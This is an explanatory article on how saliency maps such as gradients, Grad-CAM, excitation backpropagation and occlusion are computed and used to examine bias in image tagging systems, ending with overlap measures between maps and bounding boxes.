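# How saliency maps are used to examine image tagging systems

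## What is image tagging, and what is a saliency map supposed to show about it?

Image tagging is the task of labeling an image with words that describe its salient contents, usually for people to read or search by. A saliency map is a heatmap that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to one output of a model, such as the tag "man". Researchers lay these maps over photographs to find out which region led an image tagging system, or tagger, to apply a tag, and often they already suspect that it was the wrong region.

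Image taggers supply the short descriptions ("alt text") that screen readers speak to blind users. They also group pictures in photo software and let search engines find images by their contents. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this task from object recognition. An object recognition system should find every object in view, and a machine often acts on the result, as when a semi-autonomous car steers around an obstacle. A tagger should pick out what matters to a reader, and its tags can name actions, facial expressions and social groups as well as objects, so there is no complete list of correct tags. Leaving "glove" off a skiing photo is probably acceptable, but tagging a picture of a woman as "man" is an error.

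For *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) ran 597 portraits through six commercial taggers. The portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt. For one Asian woman, Imagga's tagger returned "beard", "man" and "handsome", and Microsoft's returned "man" and "necktie". Clarifai's tagged one Black woman as both "man" and "woman", and added "athlete". Kyriakou and colleagues sort the tags into demographic ones (gender, age, race), concrete ones for things a viewer can observe, abstract ones that rest on inference, and a remainder. These distinctions matter for saliency maps because a viewer can check for a beard in a particular part of the picture, but no part shows whether someone is an athlete, so it is hard to say which region should have led to that tag.

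### From picture to tag score

Researchers usually call image tagging multi-label image classification. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the task using a fixed vocabulary of labels. Each image has a list of indicators, with $y_k = 1$ if label $k$ is present and $y_k = 0$ if it is absent. The task is to learn, from many such examples, a function that maps a new image to its list.

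Many taggers treat each label as a yes-or-no question of its own. The model, today nearly always a neural network, computes a number $s_k$ for each tag, the tag score, and turns it into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_k}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of 3 gives about 95 percent. If the probability passes a threshold, the tagger applies the tag. The probabilities for different tags do not have to add up to 100 percent, so "snow", "snowboard" and "man" can all have high probabilities on the same photo. Each tag has its own score, which a saliency map can be used to explain.

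Training adjusts the network so that the probabilities approach the labels. The usual penalty for a mismatch, which Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, also use, is the binary cross-entropy:

$$L_k = -\left[\, y_k \log p_k + (1 - y_k)\log(1 - p_k) \,\right]$$

This formula uses only the label and the probability. The labels record which categories an image contains but not where they are, so two networks that reach the same probability from different parts of the image receive the same penalty.

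More data does not by itself change this. In *Recognize Anything*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a tagger with 6,449 tags for objects, scenes, attributes and actions, and trained its largest version on 14 million images. They extracted the tags automatically from the images' captions. A cleaning step located regions to remove doubtful tags, but the model still learned from a picture and a list of words.

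Multimodal language models, chatbots that accept images, are now used for tagging alongside the older classifiers. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) estimated that labelling with such a model can cost as little as a thousandth of what human labelling costs. When the model picks tags from a list of candidates, it writes them one after another, and each depends on those before it. They noticed that where the visual evidence is weak, the model has the familiar tendency to add words that usually go together. In one street scene, it added a "bus" that was not there.

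### One tag, several possible routes

An image tagger might label a photo of a woman snowboarding with "snow", "snowboard" and "man". The last tag is wrong. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied this mistake in *Women also Snowboard*, using captioning models, which write a sentence about an image rather than a list of tags.

Suppose two taggers each give "man" a score of 3.0 and, for simplicity, that each score is the sum of contributions from different parts of the picture. In the first tagger, the person contributes 2.5, because a helmet and a loose jacket resemble those on many men in the training images, and the board and snow contribute 0.5. In the second, the person contributes 0.5 and the board and snow contribute 2.5. Both taggers report "man" at 95 percent, but they have different faults and need different repairs. The first must be improved at distinguishing men from women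 in winter clothes. The second will tag almost any snowboarding photo "man", whoever is on the board.

It is also possible that no region led to the tag. In the photographs that Burns and colleagues used, those labelled "man" outnumber those labelled "woman" by roughly three to one, so a model that tagged every photograph "man" would be correct about three times in four without using the image. A heatmap is poorly suited to revealing this because it ranks regions against one another.

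Correct tags hide the difference even better. Put a man on the snowboard and all of these taggers are right, so a count of errors does not separate them. Burns and colleagues call such a model right for the wrong reasons, and they print an example in which a captioning model gets the gender word right while its heatmap sits away from the person. The labels themselves encourage this. Annotators wrote "man" for a snowboarder even when nothing visible settled the matter. (The labels also record how a person looked to an annotator. Nobody asked the people in the pictures.)

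### Why labels without locations permit contextual bias

A tagger has contextual bias when it relies on what usually appears with an object or person rather than on the object or person itself. Singh and colleagues report that in COCO-Stuff, a widely used set of everyday photographs, 2,209 images contain skis with a person and 29 contain skis without one. A tagger that applied "ski" only when a person was in view would miss about 1.3 percent of the ski images, so training would do little to correct the bias.

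Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) argue in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* that if snowmobiles nearly always appear on snow and trains on tracks, labels for whole images do not contain the information needed to learn whether the word refers to the object or its surroundings. They tested this on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each category, they gathered the regions that a trained network had marked as the object, grouped them by similarity, and had a person mark each group as the object or a distractor. In 182 categories, at least one group was a distractor. Removing those groups raised the share of snowmobiles that the network located correctly from 32 to 60 percent, with no retraining. The network could evidently distinguish snowmobiles from snow but had not learned which one the label referred to.

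Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) turned the argument into a proof in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. In their model, an image consists of patches that each show one kind of thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. A patch's score is the probability that an image containing it has the label "duck", and patches that score above some threshold are marked as duck. This recovers the duck only if every duck patch scores at least as high as every background patch. But feet are often out of sight in pictures of ducks, while water is nearly always there, so water can predict the label better than feet do. In that case, no threshold separates the duck from the background, even for a learner that knows all the probabilities exactly. The model is idealised, since real networks combine patches, but it means that a map highlighting the water may accurately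 depict a network that has learned its labels perfectly well.

Researchers can measure how well a model performs using surroundings alone by showing it little else. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested this with eight agricultural image sets and four common network designs. Several of the networks scored well above chance on regions that were mostly background, and in some cases they came close to their score on the full images. These were ordinary crop and plant classifiers, and the effect may differ in size for holiday photographs.

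Context can still be legitimate evidence for a tag. Zhu and colleagues point out that a "board" in a snowy scene is probably a snowboard and one in a street is probably a skateboard, and many of the taggers in their survey are deliberately built to use statistics about which labels occur together. The survey also lists contextual bias among the field's open problems, because it produces high scores for absent objects when the things that usually appear with them are present, and low scores for objects that are present in unusual places. Whether context is fair evidence depends largely on the tag. Snow is fair evidence for "snowboard", but Burns and colleagues hold that it is no evidence for "man", and that a gendered word should rest on the appearance of the person described.

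### Where saliency maps fit among fairness measurements

Katzman and colleagues group the ways of measuring a tagger's fairness into five families. Incidence-based approaches check whether tags, images or pairings marked in advance as problematic occur at all. Distribution-based approaches compare how often different tags or kinds of images appear for different social groups. Performance-based approaches compare the tagger's accuracy across groups. Perturbation-based approaches change some aspect of an image, for instance by putting a wig on the person, and check whether the tags change. Internals-based approaches examine what the model has learned. They include saliency maps and tests of whether the model's internal features encode social groups that it has no tags for.

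Researchers can use the maps quantitatively, by measuring how much of an object's bounding box overlaps the most salient region, or qualitatively, by looking at what that region depicts. For the snowboarding photo, a researcher could compute how much of the woman is covered by the most salient region of the "man" map, or could look at the region and see that it lies on the board.

The last two families overlap somewhat. Burns and colleagues made some of their maps by covering one patch of the image after another and recording the effect on the output, which is effectively a perturbation method. Other maps require the network's gradients, the rates at which a score changes as the pixels change, and computing these requires access to the model itself. The six companies in the audit by Kyriakou and colleagues sold access to tags but kept their models closed.

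### Bounding boxes and masks

To measure an overlap, someone first has to mark where the object is. Annotators can draw a rectangle around the object or person, called a bounding box, or outline it pixel by pixel to make a mask. Masks take more work to make, and Choe and colleagues note that many datasets offer only boxes.

Whether a saliency map counts as resting on a person can depend on whether the person is marked with a box or a mask. A box around a snowboarder with outstretched arms also includes a lot of snow and probably part of the board, so a map that peaks on the bindings could fall inside the box but outside the mask. Burns and colleagues used masks of people, which the COCO photographs already had. Boxes and masks are used only to judge a map after it has been produced.

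### Three meanings of "salient"

Katzman and colleagues write that tagging is concerned with salience and that a saliency map highlights the most salient regions. "Salience" has a different meaning in each claim, and a third meaning is also in common use.

In the definition of tagging, "salient" means important enough to describe. *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* estimates this importance from which objects people name in a picture and the order in which they name them. *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (Berg et al., 2012) also infers importance from what people describe, and relates it to an object's size, position and category, and to how likely the object was to appear in that scene.

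In vision research, "salient" usually means likely to draw the human eye. Where people look and what they mention are measured separately, and *Studying Relationships Between Human Gaze, Description, and Computer Vision* (Yun, Peng and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments on how the two relate. Programs that predict gaze also produce heatmaps called saliency maps, so the term can be confusing. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) tests six of these programs. Each returns a single map per image, which is the same for every viewer and does not depend on any tag.

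The saliency maps used to examine taggers show which parts of an image influence a model's output. This usage goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman set out to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score for one class. The snowboarding photo therefore has one map for "man" and another for "snowboard", and the two may look completely different.

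The parts of an image that people look at can differ from the parts that a model weights most heavily. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) compares the regions people chose to look at when answering a question about a picture with the attention maps of models that answered the same questions. An attention map shows the weight a model places on each region of the image. The most accurate model's maps had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human ones. A general-purpose gaze predictor that did not use the question reached 0.49, mostly because people tend to look at the middle of a picture. With that tendency controlled for, the predictor also did poorly. A heatmap can therefore agree with people for reasons that have little to do with the task, and one that disagrees with them may still describe its model correctly.

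Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to lie on the object named by the class. Their network had learned from image labels alone, so its training didn't guarantee this. A researcher examining the tag "man" on the snowboarding photo wants to check whether the assumption holds there.

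## How is a saliency map computed for a single tag?

To make a map for the tag "man" on the snowboarding photo, a researcher starts from the tag score and works back to the pixels. Most methods use gradients, but with occlusion, the researcher instead covers part of the picture and runs the model again. These methods measure different quantities, so two of them can produce quite different maps for the same tag and photo.

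### Input gradients

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a model so simple that nobody needs a map. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the size of each weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to one particular photo $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$s_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

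Here $s_c$ is the score for tag $c$, and $w$ holds one derivative for each pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as that value rises slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7 on the map.

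The gradient measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. Suppose part of the network responds to helmets, and its response is already so strong that small changes to the helmet's pixels barely affect the "man" score. The gradient at those pixels is then close to zero, even though covering the helmet would lower the score considerably.

Gradient maps also tend to look grainy. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 interactive essay, reduces the noise by squaring each derivative, which makes the large ones stand out. Other researchers blur the map.

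### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the network's internal grids instead of on pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, computes a stack of feature maps at each layer. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps something like a wheel or a face, is present at each place. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that end very simply. The network adds up each of the last layer's feature maps over all positions, multiplies each total by a weight for the tag, and sums the results:

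$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

In this formula, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ is that map's weight for tag $c$. Swapping the order of the two sums turns the score into a total over positions, and the heatmap $M^c$ shows how much each position added. The two taggers both reach a score of 3.0 for "man", one mostly from the person and the other mostly from the board and snow. Their CAM maps would look visibly different, but each would add up to 3.0.

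The decomposition is exact for grid cells but not for the parts of the photo underneath them. The network computes each cell from an area of the photo that is usually much larger than the cell, so a cell over the snowboard may also reflect the rider's legs.

CAM's main drawback is that few networks end this way. Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers from three well-known networks, added the simple ending and retrained them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. For someone examining an existing tagger, the retraining matters more than the lost accuracy, because the map now describes a modified network that may have learned to rely on different things.

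### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special ending by using gradients in place of CAM's weights. Their method has three steps. Compute the gradient of the tag score with respect to every cell of every feature map in a chosen layer, and average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight. Then set every negative cell to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

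$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and $L^c$ is the finished map for tag $c$. On a network with CAM's simple ending, the averaged gradients are CAM's weights, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from the clipping.

A toy network with two feature maps of 2×2 cells is enough to follow the arithmetic. Say the first responds to helmets and has a 4 in the top left, and the second responds to long hair and has a 3 in the bottom right. All other cells are zero. For the tag "man", the gradients over the four cells of the helmet map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Those over the hair map are −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, which average −0.2. The weighted sum and the clipping then give:

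$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.6\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the finished map shows the helmet but not the hair, which counted against "man". The map would be exactly the same if the hair cell had been −1.9 instead of −0.6, nearly cancelling out the helmet. A Grad-CAM map therefore doesn't show how strongly parts of the image counted against a tag.

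Selvaraju and colleagues clipped the negative values because they wanted to locate the named object. They argue that cells with negative values probably belong to other categories in the picture. Without clipping, their maps sometimes spilled over onto those categories and located objects less well. Clipping is sensible for finding a cat, but less obviously right for finding out why a tagger called a woman "man", because the outweighed evidence against "man" is part of the explanation.

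The averaging step also loses information, because Grad-CAM treats a feature map as equally useful wherever its pattern appears. Multiplying 4 by the gradient at the helmet's own cell, 0.8, would give 3.2, but multiplying it by the average gradient gives 2.

Grad-CAM's advantage over finer methods is that its maps differ from tag to tag. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network, draws crisp outlines, but in Selvaraju and colleagues' photo of a cat and a dog, its maps for the two animals are almost identical. The researchers showed 43 crowd workers visualisations of photos containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each visualisation depicted. The workers were right 44 percent of the time with guided backpropagation alone and 61 percent of the time with guided backpropagation multiplied by the Grad-CAM map.

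### Excitation backpropagation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, pass probability down through the network instead of derivatives. The chosen tag's output unit starts with a probability of 1. It divides this among the units in the layer below, each of those divides its share among the units below it, and so on down to the layer where the researcher wants the map. A unit $i$ gives unit $j$ below it the share

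$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j':\,w_{j'i}\ge 0} a_{j'} w_{j'i}} \quad \text{if } w_{ji} \ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $a_j$ is how active the lower unit is and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the connection. If three units with activities 2, 1 and 3 feed the "man" output through weights 0.5, 1.0 and −0.4, the products are 1, 1 and −1.2. The first two units get half the probability each and the third gets none. Evidence against the tag drops out here as it does in Grad-CAM, but at every layer rather than once at the end.

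The plain version can highlight the wrong objects in crowded pictures. On a photo with an elephant and a zebra, Zhang and colleagues found that the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. To correct this, their contrastive form creates an imaginary output for "not elephant" by flipping the sign of every weight into the "elephant" output. They subtract the "not elephant" map from the "elephant" map and set negative values to zero, which removes what the two maps share.

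Suppose the plain map for "man" puts 0.6 of its probability on the helmet and 0.4 on the snow, and the map for "not man" puts 0.5 on the long hair and 0.5 on the snow. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6 for the helmet, −0.5 for the hair and −0.1 for the snow, so only the helmet remains once negative values are dropped. The snow held 40 percent of the plain map but is missing from the subtracted one, so a researcher looking for reliance on context could draw opposite conclusions from the two. The subtraction also ignores the strength of the evidence, because each map sums to 1 however strong the evidence behind it was, and weak evidence against a tag therefore cancels as much as strong evidence.

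Zhang and colleagues drew boxes around the main object in ImageNet photos by thresholding contrastive and plain maps, and counted a box as wrong if it did not match the true box closely enough. Plain maps gave the wrong box 39 percent of the time and contrastive maps 57 percent, because contrastive maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. Contrastive maps were better at picking one object out of several.

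The contrastive trick does not work with every method. With input gradients, flipping the weights reverses the gradient's sign, but the map keeps only absolute values, so the two maps are identical and their difference is zero everywhere. With CAM, the flipped map is the negative of the original, so subtracting it only doubles every value.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to an image tagger they had trained on six million stock photos to choose among about 18,000 tags. In one family picture, the map for "couple" covered the two adults, but the map for "father" lay mostly on the child.

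### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier had found the object or was using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photo and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

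An occlusion map is simply a table of such drops. For each position $j$ of the square, the researcher subtracts the score of the covered photo from the score of the original:

$$m_j = s_c(I) - s_c(I_{\text{covered at } j})$$

If covering the woman's long hair with the square raises the score for "man", the map has a negative value there, so it keeps the evidence against the tag unless the researcher discards it. The map is also based on measured changes in the model's output, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change. However, the square adds a new object to the picture, and the network may react to it.

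Covering one part of an image at a time can also miss evidence that has a backup elsewhere in the image. If either the helmet or the jacket would be enough for "man", covering just one of them barely lowers the tag's score. Google PAIR give an example with a classifier that had learned to recognise cats by a watermark in the corner of the photo. The map picked out the watermark when the squares were large but missed it when the grid was finer, because no single small square covered enough of the watermark to change the score much.

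Finer grids are also slow. Burns and colleagues resized each photo to 299×299 pixels and blanked out one 32-pixel square at a time, using a 10×10 grid with narrower cells along two edges. Each map therefore took 100 runs of the model, plus one for the untouched photo. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

### Score or probability?

All of these methods need a number to explain, and researchers disagree about whether it should be the score or the probability. For a tagger that treats each tag as its own yes-or-no question, the two are closely related. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the score times a single factor:

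$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial I} = p_c(1-p_c)\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial I}$$

The factor is about 0.045 at a score of 3 and about 0.0003 at a score of 8, so a confident tag has a tiny probability gradient. Most software rescales each map to its own maximum, which cancels the factor because it is the same for every pixel. The factor causes trouble mainly when someone compares unscaled maps across photos, since the most confident tags will have the faintest maps, or when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

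With occlusion, the map looks different depending on whether it shows changes in score or in probability. Suppose a tag has a score of 8, and covering one patch lowers it to 6 while covering another lowers it to 0. The second drop in score is four times the first. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the drops are 0.002 and 0.5, so the second is more than 200 times the first. The patches stay in the same order, but the first is invisible on the probability map.

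The argument is livelier for models whose outputs compete. These use a softmax, which turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent. Captioning models do this when they choose a word. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before clipping, the Grad-CAM map for a softmax probability is a combination of score maps:

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \ne c} p_k \left(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\right)$$

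If "man" has a probability of 0.6, "woman" has 0.4 and no other word is possible, the probability map for "man" is 0.24 times the difference between the two words' score maps. Snow that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the map shows the evidence for "man" rather than "woman". The score map for "man" shows what raised its score, including things that raised the score for "woman" just as much.

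Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores because one class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. They made this argument about generating an image to represent a class, not about saliency maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) argues against scores, pointing out that adding the same amount to every score leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged. The paper describes altering a network so that this added amount depended on one corner of its last feature maps. The network's probabilities stayed the same, but its score-based Grad-CAM maps became badly distorted. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) similarly notes that equally well trained networks can have very different score maps.

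This objection doesn't apply to taggers with independent yes-or-no outputs, where adding anything to a score changes its probability. For softmax models, it seems a good reason to use probabilities or their logarithms, which gave nearly the same maps in that paper's preliminary tests. The experimental evidence is more mixed. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM-type methods did better with probabilities, while plain gradients did better with probabilities in some cases and with scores in others.

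### Layer, sign and enlargement

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one, where the feature maps respond to whole objects or their parts but still retain their position. Earlier layers have finer grids but respond to edges and textures, which many tags share, so their maps differ less from tag to tag. With plain gradients, however, Zhang and colleagues got meaningless maps from the last layer of one network, because the gradients there did not depend on which cells were active. They got usable maps from earlier layers.

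The meaning of a bright spot depends on how the method treats positive and negative effects on the score. In the toy example, long hair lowers the score for "man". An absolute or squared gradient can make the hair as bright as the helmet, because it shows how strongly each affects the score but not in which direction. Grad-CAM leaves the hair dark, and a signed occlusion map would show it in a different colour from the helmet. If a tagger wrongly labels a woman "man" and an absolute gradient map shows a bright patch on her hair, the viewer therefore cannot tell whether the hair raised or lowered the score for the wrong tag.

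The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the photo. Burns and colleagues took Grad-CAM maps of 8×8 cells from a network that receives images of 299×299 pixels, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide. If the original photo was 640 pixels wide, each cell covers an area 80 pixels across. Software usually fills in the values between cell centres smoothly, which makes the map look like a soft glow with a well-defined peak. This smoothing adds no information. A glove and the strap next to it can easily share a cell, and the enlarged map can't show which one mattered.

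A finer grid helps to some extent. The original GoogLeNet, one of the networks that Zhou and colleagues modified, has a final grid of 7×7. Their version stops earlier, at 14×14. It classified images slightly worse but located objects better, with a localization error rate of 43 percent, compared with 49 percent for the original.

Rescaling can also mislead. If the software stretches every map so that its highest value is fully red, even a tag whose score barely depends on any region gets a map with a red spot. In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) found that caption words such as "a" and "is" sometimes appeared to have a definite place in the photo, which they attributed to the rescaling.

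### One word of a caption

A captioning model writes one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. To map the word "man", a researcher takes the logarithm of its probability at the step where the word appears and uses that as the tag score. Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability of an entire caption, which gives one map for the whole sentence. Burns and colleagues later made separate maps for "man" and "woman", using both Grad-CAM and occlusion.

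A saliency map can be computed for a word the model did not choose. Burns and colleagues fed human-written captions to their models and mapped the gender word in each, so that every model was examined on the same sentences. Such a map shows which parts of the photo would support a word such as "man" at that point in the caption.

Ramanishka and colleagues reversed occlusion by hiding every region except one. Their network represents a photo as 64 lists of numbers, one for each cell of an 8×8 grid. They gave the word-writing part of the model one list at a time and recorded the probability $q_i$ that it assigned to the word. The loss for region $i$ is $\log(1/q_i)$, and a small loss means high saliency. For example, if the model assigns "woman" a probability of 0.5 from one region alone, that region has a loss of 0.7. If the probability is 0.05, the loss is 3.0. For a phrase, they added the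 losses of its words.

The two versions of occlusion can give different results that are both correct, because hiding a region tests whether it is necessary for the tag, while showing it alone tests whether it is sufficient. If the helmet and the jacket are each enough for "man", hiding one of them changes the tag's probability little, but showing either alone gives a high probability.

A map of one word also leaves out any influence the image had through earlier words, because the usual calculation holds those words fixed. In "a snowboarder adjusting his helmet", the word "his" depends partly on "snowboarder", which the model has already written. If the board led to "snowboarder" and "snowboarder" led to "his", the map for "his" leaves out that indirect influence of the board.

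### Transformers and CLIP-style models

Many newer taggers use a vision transformer, which cuts the photo into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. At every layer, it mixes information among all the tokens through a process called attention. Input gradients and occlusion work as before. Grad-CAM works if the researcher lays the tokens back out as a grid. But each position on that grid is less closely tied to one part of the photo than in a convolutional network, because a token that started as a patch of snow can pick up information about the rider from the other side of the picture.

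CLIP-style models have no fixed list of tags. One network turns the photo into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text such as "a photo of a man", and the tag score is how closely the two lists align. A researcher can take the gradient of that score like any other. A popular shortcut is to compare the text with each patch's token separately and colour the patches by similarity. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, note that when people use such a map to explain a separate model that writes text, the map is not part of that model's processing. Even for CLIP, the map shows which patches resemble the text, not how much each patch added to the score for the whole photo.

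### Models that write their tags

Generative vision-language models, which include multimodal chatbots, place the image tokens in the same sequence as the words and write their answer word by word. As with captions, the saliency map explains the probability of a generated word. A long tag may consist of several word pieces, and the map then explains the sum of their log probabilities.

The map that takes the least computation uses the attention weights, which measure how much the model drew on each image token while writing the word. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe these maps as diffuse and dependent on the choice of layer. A few "sink" tokens also receive much of the attention although they have no special connection with the word. Another common method, the Logit Lens, applies the model's final conversion from internal numbers to word probabilities to each image token, as if that token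 were about to produce a word. For the tag "man", the map shows the probability of "man" at each patch.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki object that image tokens with very large values dominate such maps. Suppose the direction that stands for "man" has length 1. A sky token with length 50 and a cosine of 0.1 to that direction gets a raw score of 50 × 0.1 = 5, while a token on the person, with length 5 and a cosine of 0.6, gets only 5 × 0.6 = 3. Their measure, Angular Relevance, uses only the cosine, so the token on the person scores higher. It gives much cleaner heatmaps and locates described objects better than the Logit Lens does.

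A clean heatmap may not explain why the model chose a word, though. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki themselves point out that the model predicts the next word from the text positions, so changing the final-layer image tokens would not change the word. Angular Relevance therefore shows where the model's representation of the image resembles "man", but not whether the model used those places to write "man".

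Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, address that matter more directly. They divide the photo into regions that look alike, block the model's attention to one region, and measure how far the log probability of the written word falls:

$$\Delta_k(t) = \log p(y_t \mid \text{image}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{image without region } k)$$

This method is a form of occlusion carried out inside the model, so no grey square is added to the picture. Repeating it for every word of a long answer would be very slow, so a small formula was trained to predict the drops from the attention weights. The maps were scored on how well they predicted the effect of removing regions. For one model, the average scores were 0.31 for random maps, 0.40 for raw attention, 0.64 for input gradients and 0.72 for the trained formula. Attention weights evidently contain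 useful information about influence, but averaging them extracts little of it. The formula took 0.02 seconds per ten word pieces, compared with 2.8 seconds for input gradients.

### When the model is closed

Commercial tagging services don't release their models' weights, so researchers can't examine those models with attention maps, the Logit Lens, Kang and colleagues' blocking or any gradient method. A researcher could make a Grad-CAM map with an open model that returns similar tags, but the map would explain the open model rather than the commercial one.

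Occlusion is still possible when a service reports a confidence for each tag, but it takes many requests. Making a 10×10 map of every portrait in Kyriakou and colleagues' audit would take 60,297 requests per service. If a service returns tags without confidences, the map can show only whether "man" disappears when the square covers a given spot.

*AnswerMap* (2026) offers a cheaper method for closed models that answer questions. It cuts the photo into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and sends each band to the model alone, with a yes-or-no question such as whether there is a man in it. The value of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column:

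$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

The method needs 16 queries to fill an 8×8 map, while occlusion needs 65. It uses only the probabilities of the first word of the answer, and the paper demonstrates it on GPT-6-sol, a closed model, through the ordinary paid interface. On an open model, greying out the map's strongest cells changed 53 percent of previously correct answers to questions about text in photos, compared with 49 percent for occlusion maps and 8 percent for random cells.

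This shortcut can highlight the wrong areas. If there are men in the top left and bottom right corners, both their rows and both their columns get a "yes", so the map also lights up the two empty corners. The bands also can't be very thin. The map agreed best with the spot where the model itself pointed when there were six bands each way, and the agreement nearly vanished with forty, presumably because a sliver of a photo is hard to recognise.

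A more basic limitation for examining tags is that *AnswerMap* records how the model answers a question about an isolated strip, which is a different task from tagging the whole photo. Suppose the snowboard in the full photo led the model to choose "man" over "woman". Shown a strip with only the board and some snow, the model may correctly answer that there is no man in it, and the map would then not show the board's influence on the original tag.

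## How is the overlap between a map and a bounding box measured?

Suppose a researcher has the "man" map for the snowboarding photo and a bounding box around the woman, and wants to measure how much of the map lies on her. Researchers use at least five measures for this. Each captures a different aspect of the overlap, so from the same map a researcher might infer that the tagger relied on the woman using one measure, and that it relied on the board using another.

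### Five measures

The pointing game uses only the map's highest point. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the game together with excitation backpropagation, count a hit if that point lies on an object of the named category and a miss otherwise. Over many photos, the score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The final score is the average of the scores for each category, so remote controls count as much as people. Each map is made for a label known to be correct, whether or not the network would have predicted it. A tagger's "woman" map can therefore score well even if the tagger labels the woman "man".

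Energy inside the box is the share of the map's total value that lies on the object. Some papers call it relevance mass or attribution localisation. If $M_{ij}$ is the map's value at row $i$ and column $j$, with negative values set to zero, and $B$ is the set of cells inside the box, then

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}$$

The remaining measures need a salient region $S$, which contains every cell whose value is at least some threshold $t$. They compare the areas of $S$ and $B$, counted in cells:

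$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap B|}{|B|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap B|}{|S|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap B|}{|S \cup B|}$$

Coverage is the share of the object that the salient region covers, and precision is the share of the salient region that lies on the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is high only when the two areas nearly coincide.

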